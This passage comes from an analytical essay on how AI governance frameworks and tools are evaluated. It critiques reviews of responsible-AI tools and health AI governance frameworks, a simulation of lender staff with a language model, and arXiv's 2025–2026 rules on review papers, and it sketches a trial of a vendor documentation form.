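Neither team measured how often academics test framework papers. Berman and colleagues removed the 17 high-level frameworks because practitioners could not use them until someone turned them into procedures, and the 15 conceptual contributions because they did not regard these as tools. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers and general recommendations such as "organizations should consider fairness". They do not report how many papers they excluded for each reason, so readers cannot tell how many framework papers the search found.

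The boundary was less clear in practice than in the criteria. Kuehnert and colleagues' examples of validated tools include Prem's review of frameworks and tools, which was also one of the five reviews they used as sources. Even with a few borderline entries, the 36.3% figure does not describe conceptual papers.

Under Kuehnert and colleagues' rule, any framework paper with an invented case would pass, and many have one. Framework papers would probably score lower if the test were a trial with real users. The rule would also admit *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which has a section on its own validation. The framework's layers run from laws through standards and assessment methods to certification, and the paper applies them to AI fairness and the reporting of AI incidents.

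When they applied the framework to fairness, they could fill in most of the layers but noted that certification was missing. When they applied it to incident reporting, they found gaps in all five layers and wrote that this "further validates" the framework. They treated both filled and empty layers as support for the framework, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it. A stricter test would give the same subject to two groups, one with the framework and one without, and compare how many of the gaps that independent experts consider important each group finds.

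### Official tools that rely on doubtful methods

A tool can also contain a technical method that does not suit its purpose. In *Risky Analysis*, a review for the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) looked for this problem in guidance, questionnaires and software from governments and international organisations. Their figures therefore describe official tools, not academic papers. Of more than 30 items, 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of these (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised.

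Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, explain a model's output. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. LIME randomly varies the inputs for one case and fits a simple model to the results, so a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation. This is a problem for a bank that has to tell a customer why it refused a loan. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what its scores meant.

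The remaining method is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US guidelines on hiring. Suppose a company hires 100 of 200 male applicants (50%) and 70 of 200 female applicants (35%). The women's rate is 0.70 of the men's, which is below four-fifths, so regulators would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. If the company hired 84 women (42%), the ratio would be 0.84 and it would pass. But under the guidelines, smaller differences may also be unlawful, and in 2023 the head of the US employment regulator described the rule as only a check at the start of an investigation.

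Programmers have since built the 80% threshold into general fairness software, where it can mislead. Suppose a hospital's X-ray software examines 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 20 tumours in each group, and flags 100 people in each. The ratio of the two rates is 1, a perfect score. Yet the software might have found 18 of the men's tumours and only 10 of the women's. The rule compares how often each group is flagged, but not how often the software is wrong, which is what the hospital needs to know.

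The figure of seven tools needs careful reading, because a tool could be counted for only mentioning a method. Singapore's AI Verify software has SHAP built in, but Chile's standard bidding terms only mention that a supplier could use LIME. The US Government Accountability Office named AI Fairness 360, a software package with several methods, one of them based on the 80% threshold. Singapore's financial regulator was counted partly for a document that mentions SHAP and LIME but warns that such techniques may themselves introduce bias. Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* presents the finding as being about tools that "include faulty AI fixes", which is too strong for several of the seven.

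One of the seven is the OECD's whole catalogue, in which Kaye and Dixon found 15 entries that used the criticised methods. Dixon had helped create the catalogue, according to *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told the IAPP that she agreed with the concerns but that the OECD could not vet every tool. A listing in the catalogue is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked a tool's methods.

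### A stress test with simulated managers

A sound method still achieves little if its users cannot get anyone to act on the results. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for this problem in the well-known AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They set their study in consumer lending and had the language model GPT-5.5 play a lender's staff instead of observing a real lender.

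Each prompt contained the framework and assigned the model one of four jobs, from top executive down to the person in charge of the AI system. That system was either a conventional model that scores loan risk or an assistant, built on a language model, for the underwriters who assess applications. The prompt also described one of three problems: a poorly justified decision against an applicant, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who had come to rely too heavily on the system. The researchers generated five answers for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in all, and had a language model score them against a fixed rubric.

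All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the assigned job and turning the framework into tasks. Only 57 got full marks for what the researchers call governance value, roughly whether the work would help the organisation notice, decide or correct something. Twenty-two got full marks for plausibly reducing a risk, 17 for the conventional model and five for the assistant.

| Simulated job | Full marks for governance value |
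|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski conclude that authority is the main obstacle. The people closest to a system may see a problem first, but they often can't pause the system or fund a correction. This is plausible, but the rubric helped to produce the result. One of its scores was the lowest of four component marks, including one for connection to someone with authority, and that score exactly matched the mark for governance value in every job. Simons and Broniatowski warn against treating the two as separate findings. They also defined risk reduction as a further step after governance value, so it is unsurprising that no answer achieved risk reduction without governance value.

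A more basic limit is that every prompt included the NIST framework. Identifying what the framework contributed would require answers from the same simulated staff using a different framework or none.

The paper's very small p-values are also easy to misread. They show that GPT-5.5 reliably answers differently when it plays an executive. Another thousand answers would make that conclusion more certain without adding any evidence about lenders. Simons and Broniatowski write in their methods section that they do not aim to predict how real people would behave, but in their title and discussion they offer an explanation of why organisations struggle to adopt frameworks.

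Simulating staff with a language model can show whether a text gives someone in a certain job something coherent to do, at least when the model plays that person. It is an easy way to find confusing passages and decide what to ask real staff. It can't show whether a manager would find time to read the text, or whether lending would become fairer. Simons and Broniatowski argue that their test was conservative, because simulated staff know their organisation unusually well. But the simulation could also be too pessimistic, because a real middle manager can ring the executive and argue, while a simulated one writes only one answer. They propose repeating the exercise with human teams and several raters, which would help to settle the matter.

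### Why tests of effectiveness are rare

Toolmakers often evaluate their own tools, using whatever money is left from building them. Following several companies for a year costs far more than testing a tool with a few volunteers for an afternoon, and academics have little incentive to do it. Berman and colleagues also cite an older complaint about a "usability trap" in software design research, in which researchers see a usability experiment as a requirement for publication even when it does not fit the claim they want to make. Toolmakers who have run such an experiment can publish, so they have little reason to attempt a harder evaluation.

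Access is another obstacle, because outsiders have trouble getting into companies to watch people work and insiders tend to study their own colleagues. Berman and his co-authors all worked for an industry research institution, so they knew these constraints firsthand.

The tools also change, while an ordinary experiment assumes that the thing under test stays the same. A team may release a new version of a software package halfway through a study, and the developers who use it may reorganise their work at the same time.

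Finally, people disagree about what to measure. A tool that makes a bank's approval rates for men and women more equal may make its error rates less equal. Transparency and accountability have even fewer agreed measures. Someone who had worked on NIST's framework told Tech Policy Press that many questions about measurement were "still unsolved research".

Berman and colleagues point out that researchers run trials in schools and hospitals even though those settings are messy too. Pupils change classes mid-study, teachers go on strike, and governments change the rules. The US Department of Education still set up the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges the quality of studies of teaching methods and reports the results to schools.

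Researchers can run trials even when workplaces and tools are changing. A changing workplace makes the results noisier, but researchers can respond by including more teams or running the study for longer. Changes to the tools are also manageable. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into a hospital's electronic health records. Its developers monitor the agent, collect feedback from clinicians, fix the problems they find, and measure the effect of the fixes in controlled experiments. The paper also cites a randomised trial with 238 physicians that compared two programs for drafting clinical notes. These examples show that hospitals can experiment on AI products, but not that patients do better in hospitals with a governance framework. The paper claims only that this kind of continuous governance is feasible.

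Disagreement over outcomes also exists outside AI. Critics of education research, for example, complain that exam results may measure skill at taking exams. Researchers can still choose several imperfect measures, publish their choice before they start, and let readers decide which matter to them.

The comparison is weakest on incentives. Governments pay for schools and wanted evidence before they spent money on new curricula. A company that adopts a responsible AI tool seldom has to prove that it works, and may prefer not to test it publicly. Sample size is also a problem. A medical trial can enrol thousands of patients, but a company may have only a few AI teams, and if those teams talk to each other, the comparison group will soon start using the tool. Berman and colleagues therefore look to outside funders, such as the World Bank, which pays for evaluations of development projects.

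Cost and access cannot explain every missing test. Some governance documents are now written for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A researcher can test such a document without a company's cooperation by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Yet *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reported that no one had empirically tested whether the kind of specification it proposes improves a capable agent's behaviour.

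### A trial of one form

A feasible trial would start with a small tool and a decision that people make often. One example is a form on which a vendor of X-ray software describes the X-rays it used for testing, including the patients' ages and the types of scanner. Berman and colleagues discuss a similar tool for documenting datasets, and recommend writing out each step by which it is supposed to work. For the X-ray form to work, the vendor must fill it in correctly, the hospital's purchasing committee must read it, and the committee must act if the test patients were very different from the hospital's own.

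Researchers could first test the form on mock bids that contain a planted mismatch. This would show whether the form can work in favourable conditions, which Berman and colleagues call efficacy. To learn whether it changes real purchases, researchers would need a partner such as an organisation that buys equipment for many hospitals.

They would collect a completed form from every vendor and have specialists identify the purchases with a serious mismatch. They would then randomly assign the hospitals making those purchases to two groups. Committees in the first group would get the form with the bid. Committees in the comparison group would get the usual documents and a short reminder to check the vendor's evidence, so that any difference would be due to the form rather than to a general reminder. McNamara's experiment used its control group in the same way.

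The main outcome would be whether the committee demanded a test on the hospital's own patients, restricted how staff could use the software, or rejected the bid because of the mismatch. Two assessors who did not know which group a hospital was in would judge this from the committee's records, and the researchers would report how often the two agreed.

If 30% of committees caught the mismatch under the usual procedure and 60% caught it with the form, a standard calculation shows that the researchers would need 42 purchases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is realistic. If the form raised the share only to 45%, they would need about 163 purchases in each group, which would be difficult.

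Researchers could not ethically let a hospital install software they knew to be unsuitable, so they would record each committee's decision and then show the form to the comparison group before anyone signed a contract. This would protect patients and show whether the form changed any committee's decision.

The design avoids several common obstacles. The researchers can use one version of the form throughout, the buying organisation provides access, and few people would dispute that a hospital should know when vendors have tested software on a different kind of patient. The same design could test a step from a framework paper, such as making one named person responsible for the vendor's evidence. Testing a whole framework would be harder, because researchers would struggle to tell which of, say, 20 steps had caused it to succeed or fail.

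The trial would measure purchasing decisions because tumours are so rare in routine X-rays that comparing the number missed would take far more patients and years of follow-up. The hospitals that volunteered would probably be more careful than most. But even a disappointing result would be useful, because the records would show where the process broke down. If vendors left the important boxes blank, buyers could refuse incomplete bids. If committees read about the mismatch and bought the software anyway, a better form probably wouldn't help.

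## 2022 to 2026: Health researchers score their frameworks

Medicine already had tools for grading guidelines. Doctors follow guidelines about when to order a scan, for example, and a poor one can spread a useless or harmful practice to many hospitals. Researchers therefore developed AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation) to grade how carefully a group prepared its guideline and how fully it reported the process. A related tool, AGREE-HS, covers guidance on running health systems. Health researchers could apply both to AI frameworks, though neither measures what happens when a hospital follows the guidance.

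### Thirty-six documents, marked out of seven

AGREE II has 23 items in six domains: scope and purpose, stakeholder involvement, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability, and editorial independence. Assessors mark each item from 1 to 7, and a formula turns the marks for a domain into a percentage:

score = (marks obtained − lowest possible marks) ÷ (highest possible marks − lowest possible marks)

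An average mark of 4 gives 50%, because 4 is halfway between 1 and 7.

*Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the instrument to 36 documents on AI in medicine. The researchers searched seven databases, four of them Chinese, up to April 2022, and four assessors scored each document. The mean overall score was 4.0 out of 7, and individual documents ranged from 2.2 to 5.5. The documents averaged 81.2% on scope and purpose but only 39.8% on rigour of development, which covers how a group searched for evidence, judged it and used it to reach recommendations.

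Only five of the 36 documents dealt with AI ethics and governance. The others included rules for labelling CT scans of lung nodules and standards for reporting trials of AI. The five averaged 3.7, with 93.6% for clarity and 40.9% for rigour, so their advice was clear but its basis was much less so. Five documents are too few to support a general claim about governance frameworks.

Some of the published percentages cannot be right, because the formula has a maximum of 100% and the highest scores in five of the six domains exceed it. The highest score for clarity is 116.7%, which would require an average mark of 8 on a scale with a maximum of 7. The highest score for rigour of development, the subject of the review's most important finding, is 82.8%, so that domain shows no visible sign of the error.

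### Nineteen governance frameworks

The 2026 review by Alami and colleagues comes closest to grading framework papers as a group, because it included only documents presented as AI governance for health systems. Of its 19 frameworks, 15 are peer-reviewed articles and four are reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

The team started with 10,175 records, had 9,210 left after removing duplicates, and read 163 documents in full. The database search found only 11 of the 19 frameworks. The other eight came from websites and reference lists, so a team that repeated only the database search would miss them. The selection rules were also open to interpretation, since they exclude conference proceedings but one of the 19 frameworks appeared in the proceedings of an ACM conference.

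Six of the 19 frameworks came out of primary studies, in which researchers collected new data. Those data helped to build the frameworks but do not show whether they work.

Alami and colleagues found no instrument made for governance frameworks, so they adapted AGREE-HS. It has five items, each marked from 1 to 7:

- **Topic:** how clearly the document describes the problem and why it matters
- **Participants:** who took part, from which disciplines, and with what conflicts of interest
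- **Methods:** how systematically and openly the group developed the framework
- **Recommendations:** whether the advice is clear and feasible and takes account of ethics, equity and politics
- **Implementability:** what the document says about barriers, resources, sustainability and use elsewhere

Fourteen of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or lower on methods, and 17 did on implementability. The published marks average 5.1 for participants, 4.9 for topic, 3.8 for recommendations, 3.2 for methods and 2.2 for implementability. Eight frameworks got the lowest possible mark for implementability. The two with the best overall scores, from the WHO in 2024 and from a team led by Jessica Morley in 2022, each got 2 for implementability.

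Assessors score implementability on what a document reports, giving a 1 when it has no relevant information, so a low score doesn't mean that hospitals tried the framework and failed. One framework that scored a 2, by Bedoya and colleagues, was already in use. According to Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Duke University Health System had adopted it and was using it to oversee 52 models by the time the framework was published. A hospital elsewhere would still have reason to complain that the article contained little information about the cost or the likely obstacles.

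### How two opposite frameworks both scored 53%

The overall score uses the same kind of formula as AGREE II. Five items with a mark of 1 give a total of 5, and five with a mark of 7 give 35, so:

overall score = (total − 5) ÷ 30

Liao and colleagues wrote about governing AI in one large American health system, and Arnaout and colleagues wrote about governing it in British Columbia. The two papers have similar total scores, though their individual marks differ a great deal.

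| Framework | Participants | Topic | Methods | Recommendations | Implementability | Total | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 16 ÷ 30 = 53% |
| Arnaout and colleagues | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 21 | 16 ÷ 30 = 53% |

Liao's article and Arnaout's both scored 53%, but they would help different readers. Liao's would be more useful to a hospital manager who needs to know what staff and money a governance committee requires, and Arnaout's to an official who has to explain why a province needs one. The total doesn't show this difference because a high mark on one item can make up for a low mark on another. Nor does it show that both articles scored 2 for methods. Anyone choosing between frameworks should therefore compare the five marks rather than the total.

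Alami and colleagues also rated both frameworks "high quality", but that label is relative. They split their sample into thirds, with scores above 51% rated high, above 41% moderate, and the rest low, so some frameworks would have earned the top label however poor the whole sample was. A score of 51% corresponds to an average mark of about 4 out of 7. Wang, Li and colleagues called an AGREE II score high only above 70%. Just two of the 19 frameworks would pass that threshold, although the two instruments are not strictly comparable.

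A single point can also decide a framework's rating. Three of the seven "high quality" frameworks have exactly 21 points, the minimum for that rating, and Solaiman's framework is rated "moderate" with 20. Two assessors scored every framework independently and settled their differences by consensus, but the article doesn't report how often they differed, so readers can't tell whether a one-point gap is meaningful. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that several items call for judgment.

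The article includes every mark, so readers can check the totals. Seventeen of the 19 overall scores are correct, and the two errors don't change either framework's label. The marks for a German university hospital's framework, by Apfelbacher and colleagues, add up to 9 points, or 13%, but the table lists 31%, which no set of whole marks can produce. The marks for Kim and colleagues' 2026 framework add up to 24 points, or 63%, but the table lists 67%.

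### What the frameworks left out

The review also recorded what the 19 frameworks contain, which is more useful to a hospital than the scores. Eighteen include some form of validation or evaluation, and three of these recommend a silent trial, in which the software runs on real clinical data but clinicians don't see the results. The hospital with the X-ray software could run such a trial before relying on the software's results.

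Fourteen of the 19 frameworks call for identifying the need or problem the AI is meant to address, but none provides a tool or guideline for this. Fourteen cover data security and only six cover data quality, although poor data can make a secure system useless. All 19 recommend putting a multidisciplinary body in charge. They assign other responsibilities so differently, and so many to several actors jointly, that Alami and colleagues gave up trying to summarise who should do what. This is a serious gap, since a framework is supposed to settle these responsibilities.

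### Frameworks for judging clinical AI

*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) appeared a few weeks after Alami's review and covers 46 documents of a different kind. Most are checklists for people who develop, report or review studies of medical AI. CONSORT-AI, for example, lists what a report of a randomised trial of an AI system should contain. These documents are closer to the tools than to the framework papers, and figures about them do not describe governance frameworks.

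The finding most likely to be quoted is that only 11.4% of the frameworks "achieved methodological rigor". The review uses this phrase for frameworks that require anyone testing an AI model to use data independent of the training data and to consider the design of the study that produced the test data. The X-ray software, for example, would have to be tested on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images, and the tester would have to consider how that hospital chose its patients. A framework can meet this standard even if nobody has tested the framework itself.

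The percentages in the review also have different bases, which the abstract does not explain.

| Finding | Percentage | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more institutions developed the framework | 63% | 29 of 46 documents |
| The framework reports at least one technical performance metric | 31.8% | 14 of 44 documents |
| "Complete" evaluation, the basis of the claim about rigour | 11.4% | 5 of 44 documents |
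| Someone tested the framework empirically | 4.3% | 2 of 46 documents |
| Attention to human oversight | 24.4% | Apparently 22 of 90 possible points |

The base of 44 leaves out two documents that deal only with ethics. The last row uses a points system, in which a document earned 2 points for covering one of UNESCO's ten ethical principles directly, 1 for covering it indirectly and 0 for not covering it. The published percentages fit a maximum of 90 points per principle, which would mean 45 documents. If so, the 24.4% for human oversight represents 22 points, which could come from as few as 11 documents or as many as 22, so it can't be read as the share of frameworks that address human oversight.

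The 11.4% comes from a count of five "complete" frameworks, but the text names six, and the table classes the sixth, a guideline for prediction models built on clustered data, as "wrong". According to the abstract, most frameworks relied on partial validation, but the table lists only five as partial, three as wrong and the other 31 as "not reported". The data instead support the conclusion that most of these documents set no clear requirement for external validation. This is not a failing in many of them, which include a manual on writing prompts for public health work and a review of dental schools' policies that, according to the table, "does not create or validate an evaluation framework".

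The 4.3% is far below Kuehnert and colleagues' 36.3% for general tools, but the 36.3% also included tests on invented cases. One of the two tested frameworks is APPRAISE-AI, a scoring tool for studies of AI in clinical decisions. Its developers measured how consistently people scored the same studies and whether the scores correlated with experts' opinions. The other is a 28-item questionnaire about whether a decision support system succeeds with its users, which its developers tested with statistical methods from psychology. These are good checks of measurement, but they don't show whether care improves. Neither framework is among the five that the review called rigorous about AI models, so none of those five had been tested.

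### Two reviews of the same literature

Alami and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no systematic review had identified and synthesised AI governance frameworks in health systems, but Hussein and colleagues had published one four months earlier. Alami's team updated its search in March 2026 and found a framework by Kim and colleagues, published in the same journal and year as Hussein's review, but did not cite the review itself. They did cite a 2022 literature review of frameworks for AI in medicine by Crossnohere and colleagues, a 2025 systematic review of guidelines and frameworks by Shiferaw and colleagues, and the review by Wang, Li and colleagues, who also reported knowing of no earlier one. In their discussion, Alami and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that theirs is the first review to cover four levels of governance, from single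 organisations to international bodies, and also assess quality.

Two teams each built a framework from much the same literature, and the later team apparently didn't know of the earlier one's work. Comparing the two frameworks shows how far the literature by itself determines the result, though it isn't a strict test of whether the derivation is reproducible, because the teams followed different rules.

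| | Alami and colleagues | Hussein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Eight databases, websites and reference lists | PubMed, then only selected journals |
| Period | November 2014 to March 2026 | 2019 to 2024 |
| Languages | English, French, Spanish, Portuguese | English |
| Main condition | Presented as AI governance for health systems | Comprehensive guidance on introducing AI in health care |
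| Reports outside journals | Included | Excluded, with two exceptions |
| Quality scores | Adapted AGREE-HS | None for journal articles |
| Frameworks included | 19 | 29 (the abstract has 35) |

Hussein's team kept only articles from "carefully selected relevant journals", which cut the total from 2,110 to 260. The paper doesn't name the journals, so nobody could repeat the step that removed 88% of the articles. The team then added two well-known frameworks by hand because PubMed had not indexed them when the team searched it.

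The two collections share five documents, about a quarter of Alami's 19 and a sixth of Hussein's 29. Different rules explain part of the difference, since four of Alami's documents are reports and two came out too late for Hussein's search. Still, Hussein's team included only five of the remaining 13, which are all journal or conference papers.

Some of Hussein's choices are also hard to predict from the review's rules. The review excluded papers on a single aspect of AI implementation, but five of the 29 papers it included cover only one of its seven domains, according to its own table. One of these five is the protocol for a review that had not yet taken place. The review also included the study by Obermeyer and colleagues of the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, which is important evidence of a problem but not a governance framework.

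The five shared documents allow a more direct comparison, because both teams recorded what each one covers.

| Framework | Alami: overall score | Alami: processes covered, of 6 | Hussein: domains covered, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedoya and colleagues | 47% | 6 | 7 |
| Hassan and colleagues | 47% | 5 | 5 |
| Liao and colleagues | 53% | 3 | 3 |
| Reddy and colleagues | 53% | 5 | 2 |
| Whittaker and colleagues | 47% | 6 | 3 |

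The teams agree closely on the first three and disagree on the last two. Alami's team found validation, monitoring and integration into clinical work in Reddy's framework. Hussein's team lists a domain for each of these but credited the framework with only two domains in total, so the teams must have read at least one passage differently. The same is true of Whittaker's framework, from New Zealand. One team may have counted a mention that the other thought too brief.

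Coverage and quality scores don't match either. Bedoya's framework covers everything on both lists but is rated "moderate", while Liao's covers half or less and is rated "high quality". A hospital that chose a framework based on one review might well reject it after reading the other.

The finished frameworks share similar themes but organise them differently, as Armstrong's experiment with focus-group transcripts would suggest. Both teams want a governing body, a clear statement of the problem, evaluation before use, care over how the software fits into daily work, and monitoring afterwards. They drew these themes largely from the literature but organised them largely according to ideas they brought to the work. Alami's model groups them into structures, processes and "relational mechanisms" such as training and communication, categories the team took from a 2004 model for governing information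 technology. Hussein's follows the life cycle of an AI system, and the team based its categories partly on earlier accounts of that cycle.

### Three reviews, three new frameworks

Chew and Ngiam (2026) took the same approach in a third review, *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*. They observed that the growing number of guidelines, checklists and frameworks for medical AI was causing confusion, and merged 30 of them into a new one.

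| New framework | Built from | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrative model (Alami and colleagues) | 19 frameworks | Structures, six processes and four relational mechanisms, at four levels from organisational to international |
| HAIRA (Hussein and colleagues) | 29 documents | Seven domains, at five levels of maturity |
| ETEPAI (Chew and Ngiam) | 30 guidelines, checklists and frameworks | Four stages from design to use, with ethical, technical and epidemiological points in each |

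There is a serious case for merging frameworks. A developer who has to read 30 long, overlapping documents may miss the few points that matter most, or not read the documents at all. Chew and Ngiam offer a short, footnoted list of questions to ask at each stage, beginning with what problem the AI model is meant to solve and whether it is necessary. Merging can also expose a gap that no single document reveals, such as the neglect of data quality. Hussein and colleagues found that most comprehensive frameworks assume the staff and money of a large academic hospital. Their "readiness assessment", HAIRA, adds a lower target that a small clinic can reach.

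But a merged framework saves work only if people can use it instead of its sources. Chew and Ngiam compare ETEPAI to an annotated table of contents and refer readers to the original documents for full explanations, so a developer who follows this advice has 31 documents to consult.

Merging doesn't remove weak advice by itself either. ETEPAI suggests SHAP and LIME with no accompanying warning about the weaknesses that Kaye and Dixon described. Hussein and colleagues' summary keeps recommendations that at least two articles support, so it selects them by popularity.

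Alami and colleagues were in a better position because they had scored their sources. They still built their model from all 19 frameworks, and the article doesn't describe giving more weight to the higher-rated ones. Nine of the 19 cover integrating AI into clinical work, but only two of the seven "high quality" frameworks do, so a model based on the best-rated documents might have dropped that topic. Dropping it would probably have been a mistake, since software that disrupts a ward's routine is unlikely to help patients. But if the scores were a poor guide to what belongs in the model, it is unclear how readers should use them.

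None of the three articles describes a trial of its new framework. Alami and colleagues write that their model is not ready for decision-makers to implement, and they propose expert panels, consultation with users and pilot tests. Chew and Ngiam's method was a search and a synthesis, yet their abstract concludes that applying ETEPAI "ensures" comprehensive consideration from conception to execution, which only a study of people using it could show. Hussein and colleagues write that there is little evidence that any of these frameworks improve outcomes, and they recommend randomised trials. They report no such trial of HAIRA, but they call its practicality a significant strength.

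HAIRA is at least specific enough to test. A hospital rates itself in each of the seven domains, and its weakest domain sets its overall level. The reasoning comes from safety engineering, where one missing control can make the others ineffective. To reach Level 3, a hospital needs a named governing body with decision-making power, its own validation of the software (including checks on patient subgroups), and live monitoring with a way to report incidents.

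If the hospital with the X-ray software has the first two but no monitoring, the article places it at Level 2. But Level 2 itself requires monitoring through regular performance reviews with basic metrics, so the weakest-link rule would put the hospital at Level 1. The correct level depends on whether "absent" monitoring means none at all or only none in real time, and two assessors could reasonably disagree. Having pairs of assessors independently rate the same 20 hospitals would show how often they disagree, and would cost far less than a randomised trial.

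## Language models make framework papers cheap, and preprint servers respond

A language model can draft a new framework paper with all the usual parts in minutes, without anyone having to measure anything, whereas arranging for pairs of assessors to rate 20 hospitals takes weeks.

A study of how radiologists use X-ray software requires data from radiologists. An author could have a language model invent their answers, but that would be fraud, and a suspicious editor could ask for the records. If an author instead has a model generate a framework that reports no data, no data has been faked and the editor has no records to request.

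Mathematicians also publish papers without measurements, and AI now writes some of their proofs. But they can translate a proof into a formal language and check it with a program such as Lean, which rejects it if any step doesn't follow. No such program can check the claim that a hospital should govern its software in five layers rather than four. A person has to judge whether the layers make sense, which may take longer than generating them did.

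A fluent paper with a tidy diagram used to be some evidence that its author had spent weeks on the subject. Editors and readers can therefore no longer rely on that sign, since the author may now have spent only an afternoon. Fluency and diagrams never showed that a framework worked, but they helped people decide what to read first.

### Submissions double in two years

The best public figures on the supply of papers come from arXiv, a repository where researchers usually post work before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then almost doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Boboris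 attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster, so the additional papers can't all be treated as padding.

Reports differ on where the growth was fastest. Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media, writes that submissions grew sixfold in computer science. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rules, gives a similar figure only for artificial intelligence, one category within computer science. Her version is more plausible. If all of computer science had grown sixfold while total submissions only doubled and other fields did not shrink, computer science could have made up at most about a fifth of submissions in 2024.

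The totals cover every field on arXiv, and neither they nor the sixfold figure counts AI governance papers separately. The claim that language models have increased the supply of framework papers is therefore an inference from how easy such papers are to generate. The inference is reasonable because arXiv reported a flood of the most similar kinds of paper.

### Peer review before posting

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv said that language models had made papers without new results especially quick to write, and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. arXiv described many of these as "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors now have to submit proof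 of peer review, and arXiv will probably reject such papers without it.

arXiv presented this as enforcement of existing rules. Neither type had ever been on its official list of accepted content, but moderators could let papers through at their discretion. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that such papers used to be rare and of high quality, so the exception caused little trouble. The moderators are volunteers who check whether a submission is scholarly and in the right category. They do not review it in depth, and they could not do so for hundreds of surveys a month.

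Some early coverage overstated the scope of the change. 404 Media corrected an article that had implied arXiv would refuse any computer science paper still under peer review.

The rule relies on journals and conferences to separate good papers from bad ones, but they do this imperfectly. For example, a journal published the bibliometric study by Korobkova and colleagues despite its unfinished sentence and its kappa coefficients for single keywords.

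### Whether the rule covers framework papers

The 2025 rule does not clearly cover framework papers. A framework assembled from 50 earlier documents resembles a review, and one that urges governments to adopt a new structure resembles a position paper. But either could also be presented as research on the grounds that its structure is new. The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* does not mention frameworks. It lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research as typically refused, and articles as typically accepted.

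A moderator therefore has to decide, and *Moderating principles* (2022) gives a rare account of how one of them did so. The author moderated arXiv's category for computation and language, and accepted three kinds of submission:

- an analytic paper, which poses a specific question and answers it
- a synthetic paper, which brings together other scholarly work systematically, for example with a well-formed taxonomy
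- a description of a new dataset that others can obtain

The moderator usually refused short papers that sketched an idea without results, but thought a more developed proposal might be acceptable. These were one person's criteria for one category, written before the surge in AI-generated papers. A framework built from a careful literature search could have qualified as a synthesis under these criteria. Since 2025, a paper described as a synthesis could be classed as a review article, which needs prior acceptance. That requirement gives authors a reason to present the same work as an answer to a research question.

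*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), posted on arXiv in November 2026, proposes a framework for judging AI policy by whether a person can learn that AI influenced a decision about them, challenge the decision and get it corrected. The first page names no journal or conference that had accepted the paper. That doesn't show that arXiv made an exception, since authors can send proof of acceptance without printing it, and this paper may not have needed proof.

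It may not have needed any because it contains new data. The team interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also coded 49 governance documents from 19 states with a model's help, and people reviewed the coding. They found that North Carolina requires its agencies to track the AI systems they run and to notify the people affected, but gives those people no right to enforce that duty. Others could check this specific finding against the documents. It shows that the framework can be used to organise an analysis of policy, but not that officials who use it write better rules.

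One paper can't show how arXiv treats framework papers in general. Someone could find out by sampling those posted since November 2025 and recording which contain data and which report prior acceptance.

The rule gives authors an incentive to add a small study. An exercise like the one in *Governance by Design*, in which two raters filled in the paper's own grid, might be enough for a position paper to count as a research article. Such an exercise does some good if the raters' disagreements lead the author to rewrite an ambiguous category, but an author could also add one only to satisfy a moderator.

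### Endorsements, suspensions and a monthly cap

arXiv tightened other rules during 2026. According to Gault, new authors had previously needed only an academic email address, but from January they needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author.

In May, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", meaning that the model made something up, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. According to The Next Web, comments from the model to its user also count as evidence, as does placeholder data with instructions that the author never removed. A news report carried by techyes adds that a suspended author's later submissions must first be accepted by a reputable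 peer-reviewed venue.

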